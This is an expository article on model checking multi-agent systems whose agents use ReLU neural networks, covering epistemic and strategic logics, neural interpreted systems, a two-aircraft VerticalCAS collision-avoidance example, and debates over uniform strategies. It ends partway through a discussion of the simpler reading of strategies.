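# Verifying multi-agent systems with neural network components against strategic and epistemic properties

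## Background: agents, strategies, knowledge and neural networks

A multi-agent system consists of several decision-makers, such as pilots, robots or computer programs, that act in a shared environment. Formal verification means proving that a system behaves as intended in every situation it can reach, including untested ones. Researchers have verified multi-agent systems for decades, assuming that programmers wrote each agent's rules by hand, but many systems no longer fit that assumption. A self-driving car, for example, may interpret its camera images with a neural network (a function whose parameters come from training on data) and then compute the steering angle with hand-written rules.

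*Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) uses two aircraft on conflicting courses as its running example. Each aircraft has a collision avoidance system that uses neural networks to compute an advisory every second, and the pilot responds by choosing an acceleration that the advisory permits. The networks come from a research prototype called VerticalCAS. The danger is a near mid-air collision, in which the aircraft are less than 100 feet apart vertically and less than 500 feet apart horizontally.

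One can ask two quite different things about this encounter:

- Can one pilot keep the aircraft apart, whatever the other pilot does?
- Does a pilot know that the aircraft are safely apart?

Strategic properties concern agents' abilities, and epistemic properties concern their knowledge. Two aircraft may be a safe distance apart without either pilot being able to know it.

### Model checking

Model checking answers such questions automatically. An engineer models the system S as a set of possible states and the transitions between them, and writes the desired property as a logical formula φ. A program called a model checker then determines whether S satisfies φ, written S ⊨ φ. For the systems discussed here, this means that φ is true in every initial state of S.

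Early model checkers handled only temporal properties, such as "no run of the system ever reaches an error state". Kouvaros (2023) explains in the overview *Towards Formal Verification of Neuro-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* that for multi-agent systems, the properties can also concern what agents know and what they can achieve. Large systems are difficult to check because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of variables. Twenty yes-or-no variables give about a million states. However, according to Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi (2015) in *MCMAS*, a paper on the model checker of that name, compact representations of sets of states make it possible to check systems with 10^25 states or more.

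### Interpreted systems

Reasoning about knowledge and ability requires a model that records what each agent has access to. The standard formalism for this is the interpreted system. Lomuscio and colleagues illustrate it with the bit transmission protocol, in which a sender tries to get a single bit to a receiver over a channel that may lose messages in either direction but never alters them.

- **Local states.** An agent's local state is everything the agent has access to. The sender's local state holds the value of the bit and whether an acknowledgement has arrived, which makes four possibilities. The receiver's has three: nothing received, 0 received, 1 received.
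- **Protocols.** A protocol is the rule that says which actions an agent may take in a given local state. Until an acknowledgement arrives, the sender must keep sending the bit; afterwards it must do nothing. A protocol can also leave a choice open. The channel, which plays the part of the environment, may at any step deliver messages both ways, one way only or not at all.
- **Joint actions.** At each step all the agents and the environment act at once. A joint action lists one action for each of them.
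- **Transition functions.** An agent's next local state depends on its current local state and on the joint action. The receiver's state changes from "nothing received" to "0 received" if the sender sends 0 and the channel delivers it.

A global state combines the local states of all agents with the state of the environment. A run is an infinite sequence of global states in which a permitted joint action leads from each state to the next. Ignoring the channel's state, the sender and receiver have 4 × 3 = 12 combinations of local states, but only six ever occur. For example, the sender never has an acknowledgement when the receiver has received nothing.

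### What an agent knows

Two global states are indistinguishable to an agent if its local state is the same in both. The formula K_a φ, "agent a knows φ", is true in a global state if φ holds in every reachable global state that a cannot distinguish from it. Since the actual state is among these, an agent can know only what is true.

In the bit transmission protocol, a sender without an acknowledgement is in the same local state whether or not the bit has arrived. It therefore does not know that the receiver has the bit, even when the receiver does. Once the sender gets the acknowledgement, the receiver has the bit in every reachable state the sender considers possible, so the sender knows that the bit arrived. If the definition of knowledge also counted combinations of local states that no run produces, the sender could never rule out that the receiver lacks the bit.

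Knowledge operators can be nested. Once the sender has received an acknowledgement of a 0, it knows that the receiver knows that the bit is 0, because the receiver knows this in every state that the sender considers possible. The bit's value does not become common knowledge, which would require that both agents know it, both know that both know it, and so on without end. The receiver cannot tell whether its acknowledgement arrived, so in some states that it considers possible, the sender does not know whether the bit arrived.

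This notion of knowledge is about access to information and involves no psychology. It depends only on the agent's current local state, so an earlier observation counts only if that state still contains a record of it.

In the aircraft example, a pilot's local state consists of the aircraft's own climb rate and the latest advisory. The pilot knows that the aircraft are safely apart if and only if they are safely apart in every reachable global state with that climb rate and advisory. Because a network computes the advisory, checking this means finding out which situations lead the network to the same output.

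### What a group can bring about

Ordinary temporal logics describe what happens on every run or on at least one run, and neither quite expresses whether the pilot can keep the aircraft apart. Requiring the aircraft to stay apart on some run is too weak, because that run may depend on the other pilot's goodwill, while requiring it on every run is too strong, because the pilot in question makes bad choices on some runs.

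In *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (2002), Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman introduced a logic of the same name, with operators that name the group of players whose abilities are being described. One of their examples is a train that needs a controller's permission to enter a gate. Ordinary temporal logic can express that, whenever the train is outside, there is some run on which it stays outside, but it does not specify who would keep it there. The new operators can express, as separate properties, that the controller can keep out a train without permission and that the controller cannot force a train in.

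Two operators are needed for what follows. Γ stands for a group of agents, and X^k φ means that φ holds after k steps.

- **⟪Γ⟫X^k φ**: the group Γ can bring about φ at step k, whatever the others do.
- **⟦Γ⟧X^k φ**: whatever Γ does, φ can still come about at step k.

The formula ⟪Γ⟫X φ is true if the members of Γ can together choose actions that make φ hold in the next state, whatever the other agents do. The dual operator ⟦Γ⟧ gives the formula ⟦Γ⟧X φ, which is true exactly when Γ cannot ensure that φ is false in the next state. The pilot's question can now be written precisely as ⟪own⟫X^k safe, where "own" is the pilot and "safe" means more than 100 feet of vertical separation.

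If one pilot can guarantee safety, the other cannot prevent it, but the converse does not hold. Alur and colleagues prove this with a four-outcome game, adapted here to aircraft. Two aircraft are at the same altitude, and the pilots must choose simultaneously whether to climb or descend. They are safe if their choices differ. Neither pilot can guarantee safety or a collision, because the other may make either choice. So ⟪own⟫X safe is false, while ⟦int⟧X safe is true, where "int" is the pilot of the other aircraft (the intruder). The two formulas differ because the pilots choose simultaneously. When players take turns and see each other's moves, as in the train example, one side can enforce any outcome that the other cannot prevent.

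In the original logic, a player may base each move on the entire history of the game, whereas an agent in an interpreted system can use only its local state. It therefore matters whether strategies must be uniform, meaning that they prescribe the same action in all states the agent cannot tell apart.

### Neural networks as piecewise-linear functions

A feed-forward neural network passes its input, a list of numbers, through a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of constants b, and applies a simple function to each resulting number. In the networks considered here, that function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), so a layer turns a list x into ReLU(Wx + b). Training sets the weights and constants, and they stay fixed during verification.

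ReLU outputs 0 for a negative input x and x otherwise, so it is piecewise-linear, meaning that it is linear on each of finitely many regions. A network built from ReLU units is piecewise-linear too. Once every unit is fixed to its zero piece or its x piece, each layer only multiplies its inputs by fixed weights and adds constants, and a chain of such steps can be collapsed into one. With finitely many units, there are finitely many ways to fix the pieces. For example, the two-unit network ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1) has three linear regions. Its output is 0 when x is below 0, x when x lies between 0 and 1, and 1 when x is above 1. The fourth pattern, with the first unit at zero and the second active, cannot occur because x would have to be both negative and at least 1.

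Real networks have far more regions. Each VerticalCAS network has seven hidden layers of 45 units, or 315 units, which allows up to 2^315 patterns, though many may match no input. Enumerating them is infeasible, but the structure is still useful because a solver can represent each unit exactly with a few linear constraints and a variable that takes the value 0 or 1.

### One network or a closed loop

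Most work on verifying neural networks concerns a single network on its own. The problem is to determine whether any input in a given set produces an output in another given set. The best-known case is the robustness of image classifiers, where the inputs are all the imperceptible alterations of one picture and the unwanted outputs are all the wrong labels. Testing cannot rule out an unwanted output, since the input set is usually infinite. Kouvaros notes that the problem is solvable but NP-complete for ReLU networks, so no known method is fast in every case.

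An agent uses its network repeatedly, and each use affects the next. *Reachability Analysis for Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes this closed loop from the open loop of a single network. Its example is a pendulum that a network has to keep upright. The network takes the pendulum's angle and angular velocity as input and outputs a torque, which changes both values, and the new values become the next input. If s is the current state, f the network and t the physics, the next state is t(s, f(s)), and the one after that requires another pass through both f and t.

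Checking that the torque always stays below some limit involves one pass through the network, but checking that the pendulum is still near upright after ten steps involves ten passes, with the physics in between, for all starting positions at once. A network can meet every requirement specified for its individual outputs and still drive the system into a bad state over several steps.

With several agents, the number of possible action sequences also multiplies at each step. If each of two pilots chooses between two accelerations every second, there are four joint actions per step and 4^5 = 1,024 possible sequences after five seconds. The advisories complicate this further because VerticalCAS uses nine networks, and the previous advisory determines which one computes the next.

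Kouvaros reports that when the number of steps is unlimited, even reachability (whether the system ever enters a given state) is undecidable for closed-loop systems with neural components. This means that no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every such system. Much of the research therefore concentrates on bounded properties, whose truth depends only on a fixed number of steps.

### Why older model checkers do not accept neural agents

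Tools for checking knowledge and strategy in multi-agent systems existed well before work on verifying systems with neural components. MCMAS, a prominent example, takes a description of the agents in a dedicated language, ISPL, and supports temporal, epistemic and strategic formulas. Two of its design choices rule out neural agents.

The input language is the more obvious obstacle. An ISPL model defines each agent's variables, protocol and transitions. The variables are true-or-false values, items from a list, or whole numbers within fixed bounds, so every agent has finitely many local states. Altitudes and climb rates are real numbers, and ISPL cannot describe a network that operates on them. A modeller could round these values to a grid, but the verdict would then apply to the rounded system, and the network may well behave differently between grid points.

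The deeper obstacle is how MCMAS computes. It represents sets of states as Boolean formulas, stored in a compressed form called a binary decision diagram. This works because a finite set of states can be numbered in binary and because basic facts are quick to evaluate. In a symbolic system, checking whether "the bit is 0" in a given state takes constant time. With neural agents, as Kouvaros points out, evaluating a basic fact can mean computing a network's outputs over an infinite set of inputs, which is the NP-complete problem again.

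Tools for verifying single networks, by contrast, could handle real numbers and ReLU units but could not represent multiple agents, protocols or knowledge. When Akintunde and colleagues published their aircraft study in 2020, they knew of no other tool that supported both multiple agents with neural components and strategic properties. They started by keeping the interpreted system and letting a network supply part of each agent's local state.

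## Neural interpreted systems: a model of agents that perceive through networks

Akintunde and colleagues call the resulting model a neural interpreted system (NIS). Its states may contain real numbers, so an agent, unlike one in MCMAS, can have infinitely many local states. Hand-written rules still choose the actions. Akintunde and colleagues call the agents neural-symbolic because they combine a trained part with a programmed one.

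### The parts of an agent

An agent a in a NIS has five components:

- **Local states (L_a).** Each local state is a pair. The private state holds what the agent keeps track of itself, such as its own climb rate, and the percept holds the latest output of its perception network.
- **Observation function (obs_a).** This function takes the agent's local state and the environment's state and returns a new percept. A piecewise-linear network computes it, or a piecewise-linear combination of several networks.
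- **Actions (Act_a).** The agent has finitely many actions, and at least one.
- **Protocol (prot_a).** As in any interpreted system, the protocol gives the permitted actions in each local state. There is always at least one.
- **Transition function (tr_a).** As before, the inputs are the agent's local state and the joint action, but the function returns only the next private state.

The environment has states, actions, a protocol and a transition function, but no percept. Each of its states is a list of real numbers. The system consists of the agents, the environment, a set I of initial global states, and a labelling function V that specifies the global states in which each basic fact, such as "safe", is true.

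### One cycle

The system moves from one global state to the next in four stages.

1. Each agent chooses an action that its protocol permits in its current local state. The environment does the same.
2. All of them perform their chosen actions at the same time.
3. The transition functions compute the new private states and the new state of the environment. Each agent now has a new private state and an old percept.
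4. Each agent's network takes this intermediate local state and the new environment state as input. Its output replaces the old percept.

The network runs last in each cycle, so an agent acts on the percept from the end of the previous cycle. The modeller sets the percepts in each initial state, so the first joint action does not depend on any network.

The joint action determines the next global state, so branching occurs only when the protocol of an agent or the environment permits more than one action. An environment with several permitted actions can represent wind or a lossy channel, but the model does not assign probabilities to those actions.

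An agent's network cannot access the other agents' local states. For one agent to perceive something about another, the modeller must store that information in the environment's state. Each new percept overwrites the last, so an agent that needs earlier percepts must copy them into its private state, which has a fixed number of places. Later models put the memory inside the network.

### What the assumptions exclude

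Akintunde and colleagues require the networks, the transition functions and the labelling function to be piecewise-linear because their method translates the whole system into linear constraints. This rules out networks with smooth units such as sigmoids, but still allows picking the highest of several scores, which is a piecewise-linear operation.

Some physical systems are exactly piecewise linear. In their 2018 paper, Akintunde and colleagues describe a 1 kg cart on a frictionless track of length 10. A force a acts on it for one second, which changes its position p and velocity u to p + u + a/2 and u + a, unless the cart hits an end of the track and stops. The cart's motion therefore has three linear pieces, one for free movement and one for each end of the track. The pendulum's motion is not piecewise linear, because it depends on the sine of the pendulum's angle. Products of two changing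 quantities, such as speed times the cosine of a heading, are not piecewise linear either.

The usual remedy is to train a ReLU network to approximate the non-linear part, as Akintunde and colleagues did for sine and cosine. Such a network can approximate a continuous function arbitrarily closely, but the proof then applies to the network rather than the original function. One error measure they suggest is the average difference over a sample of states, which can be small even if the error at a particular state is large. They also note that the approximation's effect grows with the number of steps.

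The set of initial states must be linearly definable, meaning that it consists of all solutions to a finite list of linear constraints. A box, with an interval for each variable, is linearly definable. Two separate boxes together are not, but each can be checked separately because a property has to hold in every initial state. A circular region is not linearly definable either, so to cover all positions within 500 feet of a point, a modeller can draw a polygon around the circle. If the property holds throughout the polygon, it holds in the circle, but a violation may come from a part of the polygon outside the circle.

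A NIS is also restricted by its finite set of actions. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, a 2019 paper on VerticalCAS, gives the pilot a continuous range of accelerations for each advisory, for instance 8.33 to 16.1 ft/s² after "do not descend". A NIS can include only finitely many of these values, so a proof does not cover the accelerations in between.

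### Two aircraft as a neural interpreted system

Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, present VerticalCAS as a notional example based loosely on an early prototype of ACAS X, a real collision avoidance system for aircraft. ACAS X looks up scores for its possible advisories in a large table, which neural networks can compress. In their version, only one aircraft, the ownship, carries the system, and the other, the intruder, flies level. Akintunde and colleagues created a version called VCAS[2], in which both aircraft carry the system and can climb and descend.

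The environment's state consists of four numbers:

- h, the intruder's altitude relative to the ownship, from −3,000 to 3,000 feet;
- v_own and v_int, the climb rates of the two aircraft;
- τ, the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation, from 0 to 40 seconds.

There are nine possible advisories. The table follows *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024), with the climb rates also converted to feet per second. Here g is gravitational acceleration, about 32.2 ft/s².

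| Advisory | Climb rates that comply (ft/min) | The same in ft/s | Minimum acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | any | any | none |
| Do not climb | 0 or below | 0 or below | g/4 |
| Do not descend | 0 or above | 0 or above | g/4 |
| Descend at least 1,500 | −1,500 or below | −25 or below | g/4 |
| Climb at least 1,500 | 1,500 or above | 25 or above | g/4 |
| Strengthen descent to at least 1,500 | −1,500 or below | −25 or below | g/3 |
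| Strengthen climb to at least 1,500 | 1,500 or above | 25 or above | g/3 |
| Strengthen descent to at least 2,500 | −2,500 or below | −41.7 or below | g/3 |
| Strengthen climb to at least 2,500 | 2,500 or above | 41.7 or above | g/3 |

Akintunde and colleagues let climb rates range from −2,500 to 2,500 and give the unit as feet per second, but 2,500 ft/s is more than twice the speed of sound. Other descriptions, such as *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), give the advisories in feet per minute. The equations of motion, however, use one-second steps and initial climb rates of 5, which only makes sense in feet per second. The unit affects whether a pilot ever complies with an advisory, because an aircraft can reach 1,500 ft/min (25 ft/s) within a few steps but can never reach 1,500 ft/s.

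Each of an aircraft's nine networks takes four inputs and outputs a score for each of the nine possible next advisories. The previous advisory selects the network, so that successive advisories are consistent. For example, the system should not order a strong climb or descent immediately after "clear of conflict", since that can confuse pilots, according to *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Sharma and colleagues, 2019). Nine small networks also take less time to run than a single large one.

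In the NIS, the two pilots are the agents, and their components are as follows.

- **Local state.** The climb rate is the private state, and the latest advisory is the percept.
- **Actions.** There are eleven accelerations: 0, ±3.0, ±7.33, ±9.33, ±9.7 and ±11.7 ft/s².
- **Protocol.** If the climb rate already complies with the advisory, the pilot must choose 0. Otherwise the pilot chooses between the accelerations that the advisory permits, two in the experiments.
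- **Transition function.** The new climb rate is the old one plus the acceleration times one second.
- **Observation function.** The network for the old advisory computes nine scores from the new environment state. The advisory with the highest score becomes the new percept.

The environment has only one action, which does nothing, so the pilots are the only source of uncertainty. Its transition function reduces τ by 1, updates both climb rates, and computes the new relative altitude as

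h′ = h + (v_int − v_own) + ½(a_int − a_own),

where a_int and a_own are the chosen accelerations. The climb rates appear twice in the model, in the pilots' private states and in the environment, because each aircraft's networks need both of them.

Suppose the intruder is 50 feet above the ownship and climbing at 5 ft/s, while the ownship is descending at 5 ft/s, with τ = 25. The ownship's advisory is "descend at least 1,500" and the intruder's is "climb at least 1,500". Neither aircraft complies yet. Assume the ownship may accelerate at −7.33 or −9.33 and the intruder at 7.33 or 9.33. If the ownship's pilot chooses −7.33 and the intruder's pilot chooses 9.33, the climb rates become −12.33 and 14.33. The relative altitude becomes 50 + 10 + 8.33 = 68.33 feet, and τ falls to 24.

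The ownship's "descend" network then receives (68.33, −12.33, 14.33, 24), and the intruder's "climb" network receives (−68.33, 14.33, −12.33, 24), which describes the same encounter from the intruder's perspective. Each network returns nine scores, and the highest-scoring advisories from the two networks complete the new global state. The pilots' other choices would have produced three other global states, with relative altitudes of 67.33, 68.33 and 69.33 feet.

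The example also shows that the pilots' choices change altitude only slightly. If the advisory stays the same, an ownship pilot who always chooses the stronger acceleration is 9 feet lower after three seconds than one who always chooses the weaker. By then both comply with the advisory, and the gap widens by 6 feet per second, to 21 feet after five seconds. Most of the change in altitude comes from the advisories, which the pilots in the model always obey without delay. A pilot's ability to keep the aircraft apart therefore depends mainly on how the networks respond to these small differences.

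The property "safe" also ignores horizontal distance. In the experiments, every encounter starts at τ = 25 and the properties cover at most five steps, so the aircraft are still at least 20 seconds from losing horizontal separation. A state that is not "safe" therefore need not be a near mid-air collision, and aircraft that are "safe" at step five may still collide later.

### From neural policies to neural perception

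The model grew out of two earlier ones in which the agent is only a neural network. In the neural agent-environment system of 2018, Akintunde and colleagues treat the pendulum's controller as the agent and the pendulum as the environment. The agent is stateless and observes the environment completely. The environment is deterministic, so each initial state leads to exactly one run.

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments*, replaced the single next state with a finite set of possible next states. The journal version, *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (2021), illustrates this with an agent crossing a frozen lake with holes in the ice. The agent chooses a direction but may slip to the left or right of it, so each move has up to three outcomes. Akintunde and colleagues describe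 the environment as partially observable, but in the formal definition the agent's network still receives the complete current state. The agent cannot foresee which state will follow.

The 2020 paper on neural agents also models VerticalCAS, with one equipped aircraft. That model's boundary between agent and environment differs from the one in VCAS[2].

| | Neural policy (one aircraft) | Neural perception (VCAS[2]) |
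|---|---|---|
| Agent | the collision avoidance system | each pilot |
| The network's output | the agent's action | the agent's percept |
| The pilot's acceleration | part of the environment's response, three options | the agent's action, two options |
| The agent's own state | none | climb rate and latest advisory |
| Order within a step | network first, then movement | movement first, then network |
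| Size of each of the nine networks | five hidden layers of 20 units | seven hidden layers of 45 units |

In both models the networks compute advisories, so "perception" in a NIS refers to the network's place in the cycle, not necessarily to interpreting raw sensor data.

The line between agent and environment determines which questions make sense. If the pilot is part of the environment, we can ask whether all responses, or at least one, lead to safety, but not what the pilot can ensure against another pilot, because the model does not treat pilots as agents. A purely neural agent of this kind also has no choices, because its network returns exactly one action for each state. Asking what it can bring about is therefore the same as asking what will happen. Strategic properties become interesting when a protocol allows several actions.

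The design with programmed choice also lets an engineer read the rules and change them without retraining the network. It makes the percept an explicit part of the local state, which the definition of knowledge requires. However, it does not directly fit agents trained end to end, because they have no separate rule that chooses the action.

A NIS can still represent many neural policies if the network's percept is the name of an action and the protocol permits only that action. This does not work for a continuous output such as the pendulum's torque, because a NIS has finitely many actions and the environment's transition function receives only actions. A modeller would have to round the torque or move the network into the environment.

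### Later versions of the model

Researchers have since developed both designs further. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (Kouvaros, Botoeva and De Bonis-Campbell, 2024) extends the NIS to any number of agents created from one template, and keeps the neural percept, the programmed protocol and the same cycle.

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (2025) models several agents with neural policies. Each agent observes a non-deterministic environment and can carry a memory from step to step. An agent with an empty memory is an ordinary feed-forward policy. The approach suits teams of trained agents, but verifying such teams is still difficult. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026) lists multi-agent systems, policies with memory and long time horizons among the open challenges.

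*Semantic Foundations of Neuro-Symbolic Multi-Agent Systems* (Gutierrez, 2026) instead starts from Boolean games, in which each player sets some true-or-false variables and has a logical formula as its goal. A network estimates the truth of the variables that no player controls and gives a confidence for each estimate. Players then choose so that their goals are likely to be met. They reason with uncertain percepts, whereas an agent in a NIS gets a definite percept from its network, even when the network is wrong.

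### Agents that see through a camera

The networks in VCAS[2] receive four numbers that describe the encounter exactly, but the self-driving cars that motivate the NIS have to interpret camera images. The state of a lane-keeping car might be two numbers, its distance from the centre line and its heading, while its network receives thousands of pixels. An observation function takes the environment's state as input, so the model must specify how that state produces an image.

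One option is to make the image part of the environment's state. The environment's transition function would then have to compute the next image from the current one and the actions, which amounts to predicting video. The other option is to add a function g that turns a state into an image, so that the percept is f(g(s)), where s is the environment's state and f the perception network. Akintunde and colleagues mentioned such a function in 2018 as a way to drop the assumption that the agent observes everything, but did not develop it. The function g would have to be piecewise-linear, as a ReLU network trained to generate images would be.

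The formal condition is easier to meet than modelling real images accurately. The same position on the road produces many different images, depending on the light, the weather and the dirt on the lens. A modeller can add variables for these conditions, but the environment can vary them during a run only through its finite set of actions. A proof also covers only the images that g can produce, so the network may respond to real images that look different in ways that nobody has checked.

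Solving the resulting problem also takes a lot of computation. *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Robustness Verification* (2025) discusses the work on NIS and concludes that solver-based methods cannot scale to high-dimensional inputs and large networks. Its tests used only one solver, Marabou, so they are evidence of a serious difficulty but do not establish a limit for all solvers. With an image generator, the unknowns would still be the few numbers in the state, but the solver would have to handle the generator's units as well as the network's at every step.

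A modeller could also leave the images out and replace the camera and its network with the true state plus a bounded error, which would make the system much easier to verify. Conformal methods can supply the bound by using a sample of test cases to find a margin that the error exceeds only with a chosen small probability. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) cites recent work on conformal bounds for perception. The verification result would then hold only with high probability, and only for conditions that resemble the sample.

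## What a group of agents can bring about: bounded strategic properties

Akintunde and colleagues state properties of a NIS in bATL*, a bounded and simplified version of alternating-time temporal logic. Each formula concerns a fixed number of steps, because no algorithm can decide the unbounded questions in general.

### The language

A formula of bATL* has one of five forms:

φ ::= p | φ ∨ φ | φ ∧ φ | ⟪Γ⟫X^k φ | ⟦Γ⟧X^k φ

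Here p is a basic fact such as "safe", k is a number of steps, and Γ is any set of agents, which may include the environment. The operators can nest. For example, ⟪own⟫X^2(safe ∧ ⟦int⟧X^3 safe) means the ownship's pilot can bring about a safe state at step 2 from which the intruder's pilot cannot rule out safety three steps later.

The language has no negation, but it loses little because the two operators are duals: "not ⟪Γ⟫X^k φ" is the same as ⟦Γ⟧X^k "not φ". A modeller can push a negation inwards until it reaches a basic fact, and then needs only a name for the opposite fact. In VCAS[2] the opposite of "safe" is "NMAC", which is true when the aircraft are at most 100 feet apart vertically.

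The operator X^k concerns step k alone. ⟪own⟫X^5 safe can be true even if the aircraft pass within 100 feet of each other at step 3. For properties that cover the steps in between, Akintunde and colleagues introduce a bounded "until" as an abbreviation:

- ⟪Γ⟫(φ U^1 ψ) stands for ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟪Γ⟫X ψ).
- ⟪Γ⟫(φ U^k ψ) stands for ψ ∨ (φ ∧ ⟪Γ⟫X ⟪Γ⟫(φ U^(k−1) ψ)).

The bounded until formula means that Γ can ensure that ψ holds within k steps and that φ holds until then. If φ is true everywhere, this reduces to Γ being able to reach ψ within k steps. The agent own can stay safe throughout two steps exactly when safe ∧ ⟪own⟫X(safe ∧ ⟪own⟫X safe) holds.

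### When a formula is true

One can picture ⟪Γ⟫X^k φ as a game of k rounds that starts in the current global state. In each round the members of Γ choose actions that their protocols permit, and then everyone else, including the environment, chooses. The formula is true if Γ can ensure that φ holds after round k, whatever the others choose. ⟦Γ⟧X^k φ is true if the others can always respond to Γ's choices so that φ holds after round k. Akintunde and colleagues paraphrase ⟦Γ⟧X^k φ as "φ will hold" irrespective of Γ's actions. This is stronger than their definition, which requires only that the others can make φ hold.

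The environment's actions are therefore universally quantified under ⟪·⟫ and existentially quantified under ⟦·⟧. Suppose a modeller adds wind to the aircraft example as a set of actions for the environment. Then ⟪own⟫X safe requires the ownship's pilot to ensure safety under every gust, whereas ⟦int⟧X safe requires only that, for each choice by the intruder's pilot, some acceleration of the ownship together with some gust leads to safety. In VCAS[2] the environment has a single action, so the two kinds of quantification over it are equivalent.

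The experiments on VCAS[2] check the formulas ⟪own⟫X^k safe (the ownship's pilot can ensure safety at step k) and ⟦int⟧X^k safe (the intruder's pilot cannot prevent it).

The ⟪own⟫ formula implies the ⟦int⟧ formula. If one acceleration of the ownship leads to safety against every acceleration of the intruder, then it is a good reply to each of them. The same argument applies in each later round. The converse fails, as in the earlier climb-or-descend game, because the ownship's pilot has to choose without seeing the intruder's choice.

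In VCAS[2] the two formulas cannot differ at k = 1. All accelerations lie between −11.7 and 11.7 ft/s² and affect the new relative altitude at half weight, so the possible relative altitudes after one second lie within 23.4 feet of each other. The unsafe band is 200 feet wide, so at most one of its edges is within reach. If it is the upper edge, the ownship's lowest permitted acceleration is best whatever the intruder does, and if it is the lower edge, the highest is best. From the second step on, the networks matter because their advisories depend on both climb rates, so the same ownship acceleration might lead to a helpful advisory against one intruder acceleration and an unhelpful one against another. If the formulas differ within the few steps that the experiments cover, the networks are the cause.

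### From k steps to single steps

Akintunde and colleagues prove a lemma that reduces every formula to one-step operators. A state satisfies ⟪Γ⟫X^k φ exactly when it satisfies ⟪Γ⟫X ⟪Γ⟫X … ⟪Γ⟫X φ, with ⟪Γ⟫X repeated k times. The same holds for ⟦Γ⟧. With k = 2, Γ can bring about φ in two steps exactly when it can move in one step to a state from which it can bring about φ in one more. The translation into a mixed-integer program therefore needs rules only for single steps.

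One direction of the proof is easy. If Γ has a plan for two steps, the rest of the plan still works after the first step. The other direction has to combine a plan for the first step with a separate plan for each state that might follow, and whether these can form a single plan depends on how plans are defined.

In bATL*, a strategy assigns to each of the agent's local states a *set* of permitted actions, and the agent may pick any member each time it is in that state. The small plans can always be combined because the set can contain every action that any of them requires, and even every action that the protocol permits. A larger set never leaves the agent worse off, since the agent chooses the action. The definition therefore needs no strategies, only the protocols and the alternating choices.

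A door with a spring shows how much freedom this gives. When the door is closed, an agent can push it open or wait, and an open door always falls shut at the next step. To make the door be open at step 2, the agent has to wait first and then push, although its local state is "closed" both times. A strategy with one fixed action for "closed" fails, since always pushing opens the door at step 1 and lets it close at step 2, and always waiting never opens it. A strategy that assigns the set {wait, push} to "closed" succeeds, so ⟪a⟫X^2 open is true. Akintunde and colleagues call their strategies memoryless because a strategy's only input is the current local state, but the agent can still pick different actions from the set at different times, as if it had a clock.

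### A system with an ambiguous percept

The agent's choice can also depend on facts it has no access to. Consider an agent that starts at x = −1 or x = 1 on a number line and has to reach 0. The environment's state is x. The agent's protocol always permits two actions, −1 and +1, and each adds its value to x. The agent's perception network has two ReLU units and computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|.

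| x | Percept | x after action −1 | x after action +1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |

Let "home" mean that x = 0. The formula ⟪a⟫X home is true at x = −1, because the action +1 leads to 0, and at x = 1, because −1 does. The system therefore satisfies the formula. But the agent's local state is the same in both cases, and no single action for percept 1 works in both, because −1 fails from x = −1 and +1 fails from x = 1.

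The problem is older than neural agents. Lomuscio and Raimondi (2006), in *Model Checking Knowledge, Strategies, and Games in Multi-Agent Systems*, discuss an agent that cannot distinguish two initial states and has a winning action in each, but no action that wins in both. They conclude that in such systems the formula means only that the agent *may* bring about a win, perhaps by guessing, not that it can enforce one.

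### The case for uniform strategies

A uniform strategy chooses the same action in all states that the agent cannot tell apart, which rules out this kind of guessing. Jamroga and Ågotnes argue for uniform strategies in *Constructive Knowledge* with a story adapted from Schobbens's *Alternating-time logic with imperfect recall* (2004). A banker sets the code of a safe to 0 or 1 and walks away. A robber who types the right digit opens the safe, and one who types the wrong digit is trapped in the vault. If strategies may depend on the whole global state, the robber can always succeed by typing the digit that matches the code. He cannot carry out this strategy because the vault looks the same to him whichever code the banker set.

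Adding a knowledge operator to the formula does not help. "The robber knows that he can open the safe" is also true under this reading, because for each code he considers possible, some digit works.

Requiring uniform strategies does not ensure that an agent knows which strategy will work. Suppose the banker has set the safe's five-digit code to 23087. "Type 23087 regardless" is a uniform strategy that opens the safe. The robber knows that some strategy of this kind works, but not which one. Jamroga and van der Hoek likewise distinguish knowing that one has a suitable strategy from knowing the strategy itself.

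The requirement therefore has two versions, which *Resource Logics with a Diminishing Resource* (2018) calls weak and strong uniformity. Weak uniformity requires a uniform strategy that works from the actual state. Strong uniformity requires one that works from every initial state that some member of the group cannot distinguish from the actual one. Only the strong version gives the expected answer on the number line. The uniform strategy "always +1" succeeds from x = −1, and the uniform strategy "always −1" succeeds from x = 1, so under weak uniformity the agent still "can" get home from both. Weak uniformity rules out nothing over a single step, because the agent makes only one decision.

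This also affects how a verification task can be split up. The initial set {−1, 1} is not linearly definable, so one would normally check each point separately. This works for bATL*, which evaluates each initial state separately. For strong uniformity it would give the wrong answer, because both checks would succeed but with different strategies, and strong uniformity requires the same strategy for both points.

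Jamroga and Ågotnes also consider a gang of robbers instead of one. If the robbers can talk beforehand, they can pool what they know. Otherwise, each must identify the same strategy independently and know that the others will too. Jamroga and Ågotnes conclude that no single notion of group knowledge fits every case. In bATL* there is no need to pick one, because the members of Γ choose as if they shared complete information about the global state and coordinated perfectly.

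### The case for the simpler reading

Akintunde and colleagues justify their use of non-uniform strategies by pointing out that MCMAS implements the same setting. This precedent is weaker than it sounds, because MCMAS also has an option for uniform strategies, which accepts a formula only if one uniform version of the system satisfies it in all initial states. Lomuscio and colleagues write in their paper on MCMAS that guessing is not considered useful for reasoning about strategic abilities and that uniform strategies are more meaningful.

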